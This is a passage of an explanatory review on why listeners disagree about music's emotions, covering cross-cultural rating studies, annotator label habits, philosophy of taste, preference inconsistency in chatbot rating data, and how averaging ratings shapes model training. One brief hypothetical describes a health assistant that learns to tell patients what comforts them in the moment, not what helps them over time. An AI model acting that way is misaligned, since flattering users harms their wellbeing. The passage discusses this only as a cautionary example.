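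Filling in missing ratings may have made countries look more alike than they are. Each player rated three of the 25 words, which left 88% of the possible answers for every excerpt blank. Yurdum and colleagues filled these in with an algorithm that estimates missing values from patterns in the rest of the data, and estimates drawn from a common pattern could exaggerate agreement. Without the estimates, and with the words sorted into the nine Geneva groups, the typical correlation between countries for popular music was only 0.39. That figure is probably too low, because sparse ratings are noisy and noise lowers correlations. Individuals still varied more than countries in the unfilled data, so the ranking seems sound even if the 12:1 ratio isn't precise.

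The second is that everyone played in English. People who choose to play an English-language game about music may have more in common with one another than with their neighbours, and nearly half of those who rated the hits spoke English as their first language. Yurdum and colleagues repeated the analysis by native language and again found far more variation within groups than between them, typically 26 times as much for popular music. But a Korean speaker who plays in English is still rating the music with English words. Yurdum and colleagues also found that the players' ratings predicted what speakers of other languages, including people in three small-scale societies, thought the unfamiliar songs were for. This makes it less likely that the players heard the music in a way particular to English speakers, but judging that a song is a lullaby is different from reporting how it feels.

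### Listeners who answer in their own language

In *GlobalMood*, Lee, Çelen and colleagues (2025) let people choose the words as well. They selected 1,180 songs, 20 from each of 59 countries, and excluded songs that had charted in more than one country. Participants in the United States, France, Mexico, South Korea and Egypt described in their own language the emotion they perceived in some of the songs, and judged words that earlier participants had suggested. Other participants then rated all the songs on the top 20 terms in each language. Only the Korean list included a term for pleading or appealing.

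To see whether translated words meant the same thing, Lee and colleagues compared agreement between countries with agreement within them. Even two groups of Koreans won't agree perfectly about which songs are happy, so imperfect agreement between Koreans and Mexicans doesn't by itself show that the words differ in meaning.

| Term | Between countries | Within a country |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.52 | 0.49 |
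| Fun | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Love | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Sad | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Rhythmic | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Happy | 0.37 | 0.45 |

For most of these terms, listeners agreed almost as much across countries as within them. Lee and colleagues emphasise the exception, "happy", which is surprising for a supposedly basic emotion. But the 95% intervals for "happy" run from 0.28 to 0.45 between countries and from 0.24 to 0.59 within them, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A conference reviewer of their paper warned that calling the gap considerable might be premature without a statistical comparison.

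Results for single words also vary between studies. In *Cross-cultural Mood Perception in Pop Songs* (2021), American, Brazilian and Korean listeners agreed across countries about "sad" and "energetic" but disagreed about "love". In the later *GlobalMood*, people in different countries agreed about "love" almost as much as people in the same country did.

For the terms it compares, *GlobalMood* supports the finding that most disagreement lies within countries. Its ratings are of perceived emotion, and nobody had to answer in English. The within-country figures are low even though each combines the answers of about eight people. By the Spearman-Brown formula, one person's rating of one song on "happy" has a reliability of only about 0.09.

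However, the comparison favors the view that culture matters little, because it covers only words with direct translations in at least four of the five languages. This excludes the Korean term for pleading, where one would expect a cultural difference. Lee and colleagues found a hint that translation loses information when they trained a model that matches sounds to text. Its predictions correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.31 after training on the original terms but at 0.13 after training on English translations, though here too the intervals overlap.

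### Lyrics and musical training

Language can also affect a rating through a song's lyrics. Gómez-Cañón, Cano and colleagues (2020), in *Joyful for you and tender for us*, asked 126 people to rate the emotions they perceived in 22 pop and rock excerpts, using surveys in Spanish, English, Mandarin and German. Twenty of the excerpts had lyrics, 17 in English and three in Spanish, and participants reported how well they understood the lyrics. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was higher among ratings from people who understood the lyrics for some emotions and lower for others.

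| Emotion | Lyrics understood | Lyrics not understood |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Bitterness | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Anger | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Tension | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Peace | 0.32 | 0.36 |

One possible explanation is that people who don't understand the lyrics of an angry-sounding song all judge it by its loud guitars, while those who do understand them differ in how they weigh the guitars against the words. Gómez-Cañón and colleagues didn't test this, and their design can't establish that understanding caused the differences, because they didn't assign who would understand each song. People who understood the lyrics may also have known the song better or grown up with similar music, and the two columns contain different mixtures of people and songs. The researchers add that asking about lyrics may have made participants pay unusual attention to them.

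The same data are relevant to the *Memo2496* team's decision to replace crowd workers with specialists. Participants with above-average musical training agreed more than the others about all 11 emotions in the survey. For anger, alpha was 0.41 among them and 0.28 among the rest. But Gómez-Cañón and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Beethoven's *Eroica* symphony, in which listeners trained in classical music tended to disagree more about peacefulness, tension and sadness. They suspect that experts differ over the subtle emotional cues in classical music, whereas the cues in pop and rock are plainer. If so, training doesn't simply remove error, and its effect on agreement depends on the music.

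### When people use the words differently

Two listeners can hear a song in much the same way and still choose different labels. The best evidence on this comes from written text. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* examines three collections of text. For the first, three research assistants labelled 1,677 short passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, choosing up to three of eight emotions for each. The two who labelled most of the book gave the same first label to 42% of passages but shared at least one label on 62%, so they partly agreed on many passages where their first labels differed.

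Some categories overlap. When one assistant chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual, and each also tended to apply both labels to the same passage, so they seem to have treated the two as compatible. When the first assistant chose fear, the second chose anticipation more often than usual, but each combined these two labels less often than chance would predict. They seem to have treated fear and anticipation as competing readings of a passage.

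People also differ in how many labels they use. In GoEmotions, where 82 people labelled short texts with any of 27 emotions, most annotators used about as many labels as others did on the same texts, but one averaged almost two more per text. In the equation, this is a listener effect, because the annotator finds more emotion in everything or has a lower threshold for mentioning it. This effect doesn't explain all the differences, because some annotators combined a particular pair, such as joy and excitement, more often than their general habits would predict, and kept other pairs apart.

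Measured agreement also depends on how missing labels are treated. The third assistant labelled only 184 passages of the Hemingway text. When the blanks were counted as judgements that no emotion was present, the third assistant's agreement with the first was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 184 passages alone, it was 0.39. The other two assistants also agreed better on those passages, which may have been easier, so the second score can't be treated as a corrected version of the first. A blank also differs from an explicit refusal to judge, which GoEmotions allowed through a "very unclear" option. The blanks in Yurdum and colleagues' data are less of a problem because a computer randomly chose which words each player would see, so a missing rating conveys no opinion.

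These differences vanish when a dataset keeps only the share of votes for each label. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* gives three sets of answers to the same passage:

| Case | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions that occur together | fear and anticipation | fear | no emotion |
| Rival readings | fear | fear | anticipation |
| Missing answer | fear and anticipation | fear | blank |

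If the blank counts as a "no", fear gets two of three votes and anticipation gets one of three in every case. Leaving the blank out changes the shares in the last case to two of two for fear and one of two for anticipation.

Numerical scales can hide a similar difference. In BRIGHTER, another collection of texts, annotators rated each emotion from 0 to 3. An average fear rating of 1 could mean that every annotator noticed mild fear, or that a third noticed strong fear and the rest noticed none. Annotators disagreed about twice as much over whether fear was present as over whether anger was present. Among those who recognised an emotion, however, ratings of its strength varied about equally for all six emotions.

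The paper calls these patterns "signatures" and doesn't claim to know what caused any particular disagreement. The patterns can appear without a difference in culture, since the three Hemingway assistants were all women in their mid-twenties who spoke English as their first language and belonged to the same research group. It is not known whether the patterns occur in the same proportions for music, but listeners could easily disagree in these ways when using the Geneva words. One listener may call every slow, wistful song "sad", while another uses "sad" only for grief and calls those songs "nostalgic".

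Having these two rate the songs again would not expose the problem. Each would probably use the words the same way the second time, so the calculation would still count a difference in vocabulary as a difference in taste. Asking them to also mark each song on the valence-arousal plane would catch some cases, because people who click on the same spot may only be naming the same feeling differently. But it would also mistake some real differences in feeling for differences in wording, since nostalgia and peacefulness can share a spot.

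## Whether an emotion label expresses a value

Two listeners who use "sad" in exactly the same way, and apply it to the same song, may still want different things from it. One plays the song every evening and the other always skips it. Anyone who hopes to learn about human values from emotion labels therefore needs an argument that connects the two. It has three steps:

1. An affective label reports an evaluation.
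2. Evaluations of this kind are part of what a person values.
3. A model that predicts the labels has therefore learned something about the person's values.

### Emotions as evaluations

Many philosophers think an emotion involves a view of its object. Someone who fears a thing sees it as dangerous, and someone who is sad about it sees it as a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this idea. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum identify emotions with judgements, so being angry with someone is judging that they have wronged you. Others compare emotions to perceptions, because a person can still fear something they judge to be safe, just as a pencil can still look bent to someone who knows it is straight. Psychologists in the tradition of Magda Arnold hold that emotions arise from appraisals of whether something is good or bad for the person.

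Music is an awkward case for theories that treat emotions as evaluations. A listener saddened by a cello piece hasn't lost anything. Their sadness may be closer to a mood, and philosophers disagree about whether moods are about anything. If the listener's sadness isn't about anything, it isn't an evaluation of the piece.

Valence ratings avoid part of this difficulty because they need not identify a loss or a danger, but philosophers disagree about what valence is. Carruthers (2023) discusses the view that a pleasant experience represents something as good. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, argues instead that a pleasant experience works like a command to get more of that experience. Barlassina's view seems to suit music better, since a listener can want a song to continue without judging its quality. On either view, a report of felt pleasantness is connected to something the listener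 is for or against.

There is much less reason to call a perceived-emotion label an evaluation. "This song is sad" describes the song, as "this song is slow" does. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Pleasure Evoked by Sad Music Is Mediated by Feelings of Being Moved* (Vuoskoski and Eerola, 2017), 19 music students rated 27 short clips of film music. On average, a student's liking correlated at only 0.16 with how sad the clips sounded and 0.11 with how happy, but at 0.76 with how beautiful. A model that perfectly predicted which clips a student would call sad would therefore be almost no help in predicting which ones the student liked. The correlation between liking and sadness might be higher for ordinary music, because Vuoskoski and Eerola picked clips in which sadness and beauty varied as independently as possible.

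Most music datasets record perceived emotion, so this objection excludes most of the field's data from the argument, but it doesn't exclude every label that describes an item. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), observed that some words carry praise or blame in their meaning. Everyone condemns affectation in writing, he noted, but people disagree about which writers are guilty of it. "Harmful", unlike "sad", is a word of this kind, so an annotator who calls a chatbot's answer harmful is also condemning it. Perceived emotion is therefore a poor stand-in for judgements of harm.

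### Enjoyed sadness

Many listeners don't avoid music that produces unpleasant feelings, so those feelings don't always reflect what people value. In *The Role of Trait and State Absorption in the Enjoyment of Music*, about a third of 68 people who chose a piece they loved reported strong negative emotions in response to it.

Vuoskoski and Eerola ran an online experiment with 308 people, most of them Finnish. Each heard two-minute excerpts from five sad pieces, including Piazzolla's *Oblivion* and a Nine Inch Nails song, and rated their feelings and how much they liked each excerpt from 0 to 100. Liking correlated weakly with how sad people felt (0.22) and much more strongly with how moved they felt (0.69).

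Vuoskoski and Eerola then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Each extra unit of sadness went with 0.43 more units of being moved, and each extra unit of being moved went with 0.68 more units of liking. The analysis estimated the indirect effect of sadness on liking, through being moved, at 0.30, about the product of those two numbers. The total effect was 0.25, and the remaining direct effect was indistinguishable from zero. Sadness seems to increase enjoyment by making the music more moving. However, listeners gave all their ratings after each excerpt, so some may have said they were moved because they liked the music.

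Schubert (2024), in *Liking music with and without sadness*, argues that people enjoy the sadness itself. He asked 50 people, mostly music students, to choose a piece that they loved and that made them sad. Their average liking was 90 out of 100. They then imagined removing only the sadness and predicted how their liking would change, on a scale from -2 ("a lot less") to 2 ("a lot more"). The average was -0.83, not quite "a little less". When asked which feelings added to their pleasure, 83% included sadness, but only 11% included anger and 9% fear.

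These answers don't rule out the explanation based on being moved, and 96% of the same people said that being moved added to their pleasure. Another 53 people, who had chosen moving music, predicted a similar drop in liking (-0.77) if the music no longer moved them. People may also misjudge how they would respond to a sad piece without its sadness, which is hard to imagine.

Whichever explanation is right, a low valence rating is not a reliable sign of dislike. A music service that treated low ratings as dislike would remove some of these people's favourite pieces from their playlists.

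One reply, reported in *Emotions of subject and object affect beauty differently for images and music*, is that listeners do not find sadness in music unpleasant in itself. In an earlier review, Schubert separated the valence of an emotion from the valence of the listener's response to it. Sadness is a negative emotion, but someone may respond positively to feeling it. A click on the negative half of the valence scale could therefore mean "I feel one of the sad emotions" or "I am not enjoying this". If this ambiguity is the problem, researchers could largely fix it by asking listeners how pleasant the experience is, as in the example of Songs A, B and C.

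Even if listeners were clearly asked how pleasant a song is, their answers might not show whether they like it. *I know what I like when I see it* distinguishes pleasantness from liking because people sometimes enjoy things they find unpleasant. One of the five people who rated Song A -0.8 might therefore enjoy it enough to play it again. *Changing the Tune* reviews evidence that liking increases with the intensity of an emotional response, whether the emotion is sadness, love or amusement. If so, how far a valence rating is from zero may be a better guide to liking than whether it is positive or negative.

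### Predicting a value and serving it

Suppose a music service correctly predicts that a song will make a listener sad. It could play the song when she wants to grieve, avoid it when she is struggling, or play it because sad listeners stay on the service longer. The prediction is equally accurate in all three cases. Ghafouri and colleagues give a more serious example, a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Such an assistant might predict patients' ratings very well.

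The model may have learned only a little about a person's values. Defenders of the argument can fairly say they claimed only that it had learned *something*, and a service that has no idea what saddens people can hardly take their feelings into account. But a person who values opera usually does more than enjoy it. She thinks it deserves her attention, makes time for it and objects when the city plans to close the opera house. An emotion label records, at most, how one performance made her feel. The online essay *Valence & Normativity* compares valence to the atoms that make up bacteria, which are essential to understanding bacteria, though a biologist needs to know a great deal more.

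### Which labels come closest to a value

Some labels leave a smaller gap than others.

| Label | Example | Why it may not match what the person values |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived emotion | "It sounds sad" | The listener may love or hate sad songs |
| Felt emotion | "It makes me sad" | The listener may enjoy feeling sad |
| Liking | "I like it" | The listener may think it a waste of time |
| Choice | Playing it again | The listener may act from habit or want an after-effect |

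Choice comes last in the table because the listener has to give something up, even if it is only three minutes. Taruffi and Koelsch (2014), in *The Paradox of Music-Evoked Sadness*, assume that people who actively choose sad music appreciate it. But their survey of 772 people shows that such choices need interpreting. Respondents reported that sad music helped them regulate bad moods, so someone may choose a song mainly to feel better afterwards. They also may not have been choosing sadness, since the emotion they most often reported from sad music was nostalgia.

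Liking and choice can also conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose A over B but rated B higher. Developers could therefore learn different preferences from the same people depending on whether they asked for ratings or comparisons. The comparisons used in RLHF are probably closer to reported liking than to everyday choices, because annotators rarely have to act on the answer they pick.

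### Can someone be mistaken about taste?

If some annotators are wrong, developers have a reason to give their labels less weight. Hume argues that some people notice more than others, though he agrees that beauty exists in the mind. He considers the view that no feeling can be wrong because it refers to nothing beyond itself, and points out that nobody takes seriously a person who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. To show how people differ in what they notice, he retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until a key on a leather thong turns up in the empty barrel.

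Hume calls this ability delicacy. He thinks a good critic also needs practice, experience comparing many works, freedom from prejudice, and good sense. His standard of taste is the joint verdict of such critics.

A developer who followed Hume would weight annotators by how well qualified they are to judge. Suppose two of the five people who rated Song A -0.8 had no experience of its genre. Giving them no weight raises the song's average from 0 to 0.2, above Song C. The developer would also have annotators hear each song more than once, because Hume thinks a "flutter or hurry of thought" confuses a first impression.

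Hume asks how anyone can identify these critics. He answers that whether a person is practised or prejudiced is a question of fact, to be settled by evidence. That works well enough for practice. But he tests delicacy with works that many nations and ages have admired, and last month's pop songs have no such record. Using the current majority's taste instead would amount to screening annotators for agreement with the majority.

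Experts also have little authority over what a listener feels. A critic might convince someone that a ballad is clumsy, but not that it failed to cheer them up. Hume accepts that some differences in taste are blameless, including those due to temperament, age and country. For example, a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. The specialists who labelled *Memo2496* were well practised, but they were all young adults, so even Hume would have reason not to treat their preferences as a standard for older listeners.

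Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), defends the idea that disagreements can be faultless, meaning that A believes a proposition, B believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. A short argument against this possibility starts with Olivia, who believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity, who believes that he isn't. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. So if believing something untrue is a mistake, one of them must be mistaken.

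One response is that Olivia means only that she prefers Matisse, which Felicity has no reason to deny. Kölbel rejects this because people distinguish what they prefer from what is better. Someone who looks at more paintings may decide they were wrong to think Matisse better, even though they did prefer him at the time. Kölbel proposes that truth depends on perspective, and that a belief is mistaken only if it is untrue from the believer's perspective. People can still make errors. Someone who dislikes anchovies would be wrong to believe they are tasty, and someone comparing two actresses may have forgotten what one of them looked like.

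Reports of felt emotion don't need this solution, because they don't contradict one another. "This song makes me feel good" and "this song makes me feel bad" can both be true when different people say them. The ten listeners differ about Song A, but they don't disagree in Kölbel's sense. The wording of the question matters for preference data because annotators asked "Which answer is better?" make judgements that others can contradict, while those asked "Which answer do you prefer?" report on themselves.

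If nobody is at fault, it is hard to see why people argue about taste. *Disputing Taste* points out that aesthetic disputes can turn into long exchanges in which people offer and withdraw reasons. Kölbel can explain some of this, since discussion may reveal that a person has overlooked something that matters from their own perspective. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, raises a different objection, that the kind of faultlessness found in disputes about taste is compatible with realism. Kölbel considers one realist position, that both people may have judged as carefully as they should even though one reached a false conclusion. He finds it puzzling that a flawless method could lead to a false belief.

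On Kölbel's view, a developer may discount an annotator who has forgotten the song or misread the question, but not one whose opinion is merely unusual. It doesn't follow that all annotators should have equal weight, which is a question of fairness. A realist who thinks one side is wrong but can't tell which has no better basis for unequal weights, so she and a developer who accepts Kölbel's view may treat the data the same way.

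Neither conclusion transfers easily from music to judgements of harm. *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) notes that people commonly accept faultless disagreement about food and comedy, but only some accept it about ethics. An annotator who considers a slur harmful is unlikely to think that someone who finds it harmless is equally right.

### Labels without a prior preference

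Hume and Kölbel both discuss people who have views. Ghafouri and colleagues describe annotators who answer without a view and others who construct one on the spot from whatever seems relevant. To study this, they found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, in which the same person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these cases into four types.

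| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A routine greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement problem | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
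| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A chatbot's agreement with a claim about people who lead insurrections rated 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The first row makes up 57% of the cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because their ratings were inconsistent, so the figure doesn't show how many preference labels in general are empty. In the wider set of nearly identical exchanges, only 20% of pairs differed by 15 points or more. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified the cases partly by content, treating inconsistent ratings of a greeting as a lack of opinion because there is so little in a greeting to have an opinion about. Greetings are probably common among exact repetitions, since few people type a long question the same way twice, and this may have inflated the first row's share.

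Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence from PluriHarms, in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts, is more worrying. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. When an annotator rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. The less consistent annotators also tended to give lower harm ratings, so excluding them makes the pooled judgement stricter as well as less noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether doing so would produce a better reward model.

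A preference constructed on the spot can still be worth learning from. Nobody has a settled attitude to a song they have never heard, so for music it matters less whether a feeling is new than whether the person would feel much the same on another occasion. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. They object to treating such a preference like an answer with no opinion behind it, or one that changes with irrelevant details such as the order of the options.

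Repeating a question won't always distinguish a neutral feeling from no opinion. All ten listeners rated Song B 0, perhaps because it left them neither pleased nor displeased, or perhaps because they had no opinion and clicked the middle of the scale. In either case, they might well give the same rating again. Survey researchers have found that adding an "I don't know" option can change the distribution of answers dramatically, and a music survey could offer one too. Without it, a model trained on Song B's average of 0 would treat listeners with no opinion as if they felt neutral.

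## Training on the average rating

A model trained in the usual way would predict 0 for both Song A and Song B, even though all ten listeners rated Song B 0 and none gave Song A that rating. This is because training commonly penalizes squared error, the square of the difference between the model's prediction and the target rating. This penalty pulls predictions towards the mean.

### Why squared error leads to the mean

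Suppose *k* listeners give a clip the ratings *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>k</sub>, with mean *ȳ*, and the model predicts *p*. The average penalty splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j - p)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j - \bar{y})^2 + (\bar{y} - p)^2$$

The middle term of the expansion disappears because the ratings' differences from their mean add to zero. The first term on the right is the variance of the ratings, which doesn't depend on the prediction. The second is zero when *p* equals the mean and positive otherwise. For Song A, the penalty is 0.64 + *p*². A prediction of 0 gives a penalty of 0.64, while a prediction of 0.8, which is exactly right for half the listeners, gives 1.28.

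If a researcher trains on the mean rating, only the second part of the penalty remains. The two penalties differ by a constant, so they have the same best prediction. Keeping every listener's rating in the training data therefore doesn't help a model trained this way, unless it also receives information about who is rating. The same algebra applies to a reward model trained with squared error on numerical scores.

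Training on average ratings is exactly equivalent to training on individual ratings only if every clip has the same number of raters. AMG1608's clips have between 15 and 32, so training on individual ratings would give some clips twice the weight of others. The weights matter when the model can't distinguish two clips that listeners rated differently, because its prediction has to be a compromise between their ratings.

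The best prediction depends on the penalty. With absolute error, the best prediction is the median, and for Song A every prediction from -0.8 to 0.8 has the same average penalty of 0.8.

### Majority labels

Labels such as "sad" and "tender" can't be averaged, so researchers who collect categories usually take a vote. If a share *q* of listeners chose a label, predicting that label is wrong for the other 1 - *q*. When every wrong answer carries the same penalty, a model therefore does best by predicting the most common label. Majority voting is still the main way of settling disagreements in language datasets, according to an analysis cited in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*.

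A majority vote can be less stable than a mean. If the ten listeners had called Song A either "pleasant" or "unpleasant", the vote would have been tied. An eleventh listener who rated it 0.8 would make "pleasant" the label for everybody, but would raise the mean only from 0 to 0.07.

Close votes are common. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), five people judged the emotion in each of 6,902 speech recordings. All five agreed on 1,792 (26%). Another 715 ended in a tie, and in 416 the winning emotion got only two votes. If a dataset stores only the winning emotion, those 416 labels look the same as the unanimous ones.

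A majority is also easy to get with few annotators. *Exploring the Feasibility of LLMs for Automated Music Emotion Annotation* (2025) judged a GPT model's labels for 400 classical piano tracks against the majority vote of three musically trained people. At least two of the three agreed on 386 tracks, which the study calls "high-confidence". If they were choosing among the four quadrants of the valence-arousal plane, three people answering at random would have reached a majority on about 250. The annotators agreed much more often than that, but the high-confidence group still includes tracks on which one of them disagreed.

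### Songs without a consensus

For years, researchers avoided the problem by leaving out disputed music. Hu (2009), in *Combining Text and Audio for Mood Classification in Music Digital Libraries*, surveyed experiments on classifying music by mood and found that all of them had kept only pieces on which the human judges agreed or nearly agreed. The researchers needed reliable answers to test their programs against. But this practice could exclude a lot of music, since the judges disagreed about roughly 30% of the excerpts in the data for a 2007 contest.

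When a dataset keeps only songs whose raters agreed, its results apply only to music that people agree about. A streaming service can't restrict itself to those songs, because it doesn't know which they are until people have rated them. Schuller, Dorfner and Rigoll (2010), in *Determination of Nonprototypical Valence and Arousal in Popular Music*, objected to selecting "friendly" cases this way and instead processed all 2,648 titles from a collection of 69 double CDs.

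Selecting items on which annotators already agree also raises measured agreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* gives the example of AffectNet, a collection of face photographs, where annotators agreed substantially more about an image's valence when they had already put it in the same emotion category.

Hu proposed using the tags that listeners leave on the website last.fm, which allow a song to have several moods. The Beatles' "Think for Yourself" ended up in five mood categories. Hu first deleted tags such as "awesome" and "favorite" because they expressed a preference rather than a mood. That makes sense for a mood classifier, but a researcher studying what listeners value would want to keep them.

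A consensus threshold is a compromise between taking a vote and keeping every answer. *Multilabel Automated Recognition of Emotions Induced Through Music* (Paolizzo, Pichierri and colleagues, 2019) applied one to Emotify's 400 tracks, whose listeners could each choose up to three of nine emotions. A track received an emotion label if more than a set share of its listeners had chosen that emotion. A 25% threshold left an average of 3.5 labels per track, and a 30% threshold left 2.5. Because both thresholds are well below half, a track that divides its listeners can keep both groups' labels.

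The cut-off is still abrupt. If six of 20 listeners feel nostalgic, the track is labelled nostalgic at the 25% threshold but not at the 30% one. Above the threshold, an emotion chosen by seven listeners counts the same as one chosen by all 20.

Paolizzo and colleagues' best program correctly identified whether an emotion was present 88% of the time at the 30% threshold and 87% at the 25% threshold. They point out that the higher threshold makes the task easier because fewer labels remain. A program that always output "absent" would be correct about 72% of the time at 30% and 61% at 25%. The result at 25% is more impressive because it exceeds this baseline by more. Paolizzo and colleagues also consider the lower threshold closer to how people respond to music.

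### Averages in current research

Researchers no longer have to discard songs on which listeners disagree, but many still train models on average ratings. In *Concordance-Optimal Continuous Music Emotion Estimation*, Akhtar, Parashar and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts arousal and valence every half second. Its training targets are the mean ratings of 2,531 songs from DEAM and PMEmo.

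Akhtar and colleagues cite correlations of 0.81 for arousal and 0.67 for valence between the best published models' predictions and listeners' ratings. These figures are averages from *A Meta-Analysis of Music Emotion Recognition Studies*, in which Eerola and Anderson took the best model from each of 22 studies. Akhtar and colleagues call them a ceiling, which is misleading because individual studies ranged from 0.35 to 0.95 for arousal and from 0.13 to 0.92 for valence. Since a 2013 review, valence has improved from 0.51, but arousal has not improved from 0.83. Eerola and Anderson suspect that errors in the ratings partly limit the models, though they can't yet separate these errors from other causes.

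Akhtar and colleagues' main finding concerns averaging across different moments of a song. A model trained with squared error learns to predict the mean rating of everything it can't distinguish, which includes these moments as well as different listeners. Suppose arousal in a passage is either 0.2 above or 0.2 below the song's usual level, and a rise is 60% likely given the sound. The best prediction under squared error is 0.6 × 0.2 - 0.4 × 0.2, or only 0.04 above the usual level. A model that is often unsure whether arousal rises or falls therefore produces a curve that is much too flat.

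To counter this, Akhtar and colleagues added a second penalty based on the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(\hat{y}, y)}{\text{var}(\hat{y}) + \text{var}(y) + (\mu_{\hat{y}} - \mu_y)^2}$$

Here *ŷ* is the predicted curve, *y* is the listeners' mean curve, and each *μ* is the average of a curve over time. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the CCC takes into account how far a curve moves. A prediction that rises and falls at the right moments but only a fifth as far as it should has a correlation of 1 and a CCC of about 0.38, even if its average level is right. The total penalty is the squared error plus *λ* × (1 - CCC), calculated over 16-second windows.

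The researchers trained the model on 1,764 DEAM songs with different values of the weight *λ* and tested it on songs left out of training. They measured accuracy with a pooled correlation and a within-song correlation. The pooled correlation is calculated across all moments of all songs together. The within-song correlation is calculated from the curves for each song separately, then averaged over songs.

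| Weight *λ* | Arousal, pooled | Arousal, within songs | Valence, pooled | Valence, within songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.843 | 0.204 | 0.705 | 0.089 |
| 0.1 | 0.835 | 0.354 | 0.680 | 0.190 |
| 0.25 | 0.823 | 0.363 | 0.685 | 0.212 |
| 0.5 | 0.819 | 0.363 | 0.681 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.368 | 0.675 | 0.210 |

With squared error alone, the model had the best pooled score and the worst within-song score. Most of the variation in the ratings lies between songs, so a model can do well on the pooled measure by predicting whether a song is generally calm or energetic. A small weight on the second penalty produced most of the improvement within songs. A simple linear model had a slightly higher pooled correlation for arousal (0.829) than the full model with *λ* at 0.5, but its within-song correlation was only 0.126.

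A within-song correlation of 0.368 is better than it looks because the target is unreliable. In DEAM's first year, ten listeners' arousal curves had an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.28. If that is roughly the reliability of their mean curve, even a model that perfectly predicted the movement they shared would correlate with the mean curve at only about 0.53, the square root of 0.28.

The new penalty doesn't restore the differences between listeners that averaging removes. If half the listeners hear a passage build up and the other half hear it die down by the same amount, their mean curve is flat. A model with a perfect CCC would reproduce that flat curve, which matches no listener's experience of the passage.

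### Accuracy for one listener

A prediction of 0 for Song A has no error at all when compared with the mean, but it is 0.8 away from every listener's rating. Most songs are less extreme, and it is possible to estimate how much accuracy is lost in moving from the average to an individual. If *ρ* and *ρ*<sub>k</sub> are again the reliabilities of one listener and of an average of *k*, and personal deviations are independent, a prediction that correlates at *r* with the average should correlate with one other person's ratings at about

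$$r_{one} = r\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\rho_k}}$$

For valence in AMG1608, *ρ* is about 0.31 and the average of 20 listeners has a reliability of 0.90. Even a perfect prediction of the average would correlate with one listener's ratings at only 0.59. A model that correlates with the average at 0.67 would correlate with one listener's ratings at about 0.39, explaining around 15% of their variance. For arousal, a correlation of 0.81 with the average would fall to about 0.57 with one listener's ratings, explaining about 32% of their variance. These results are only illustrations, because the accuracy figures come from many datasets and the reliabilities from one.

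Other recent data suggest a similar loss. Li and colleagues asked 19 listeners without professional musical training how well each of 396 clips matched its emotion label. Cronbach's alpha was 0.88 for the 19 listeners together, which implies a reliability of only about 0.28 for a single listener. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), people in Japan, Argentina and Italy rated how sweet, salty, bitter or sour music sounded, and Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.10 and 0.19.

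A prediction interval can also give false reassurance. Akhtar and colleagues' model gives a range around each prediction that is meant to contain the true value, here the listeners' mean rating, 95% of the time. For valence, it did so 90% of the time. On a scale from -1 to 1, the range would extend about 0.42 either side of the prediction. If centred on 0, it would contain Song A's mean but none of its ten ratings. Predicting how widely listeners' ratings vary requires a target other than their mean.

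Comparing a model with human raters can also make averaging their scores look better than it is. In *Singing Timbre Popularity Assessment Based on Multimodal Large Foundation Model* (2025), two experts scored the same 30 performances and gave identical scores for emotional expression only 28% of the time. A model trained on both experts' scores came closer to expert A than expert B did, and the study concludes that a single true score is "a statistical fiction". The experts' disagreement supports that conclusion, but the model's result is little further evidence for it. If A gives a singer 8 and B gives 6, a model that predicts 7 is closer to A than B is, simply because 7 is in the middle.

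### What averaging does well

The average is still a useful guess when nothing is known about the listener. For someone drawn at random from a large audience divided like Song A's, guessing the average of 0 has an expected squared error of 0.64. Using another random listener's rating as the guess would double that to 1.28. If squared error is the right measure of the harm done by a bad guess, a service has no better estimate than the average for a new user with no listening history.

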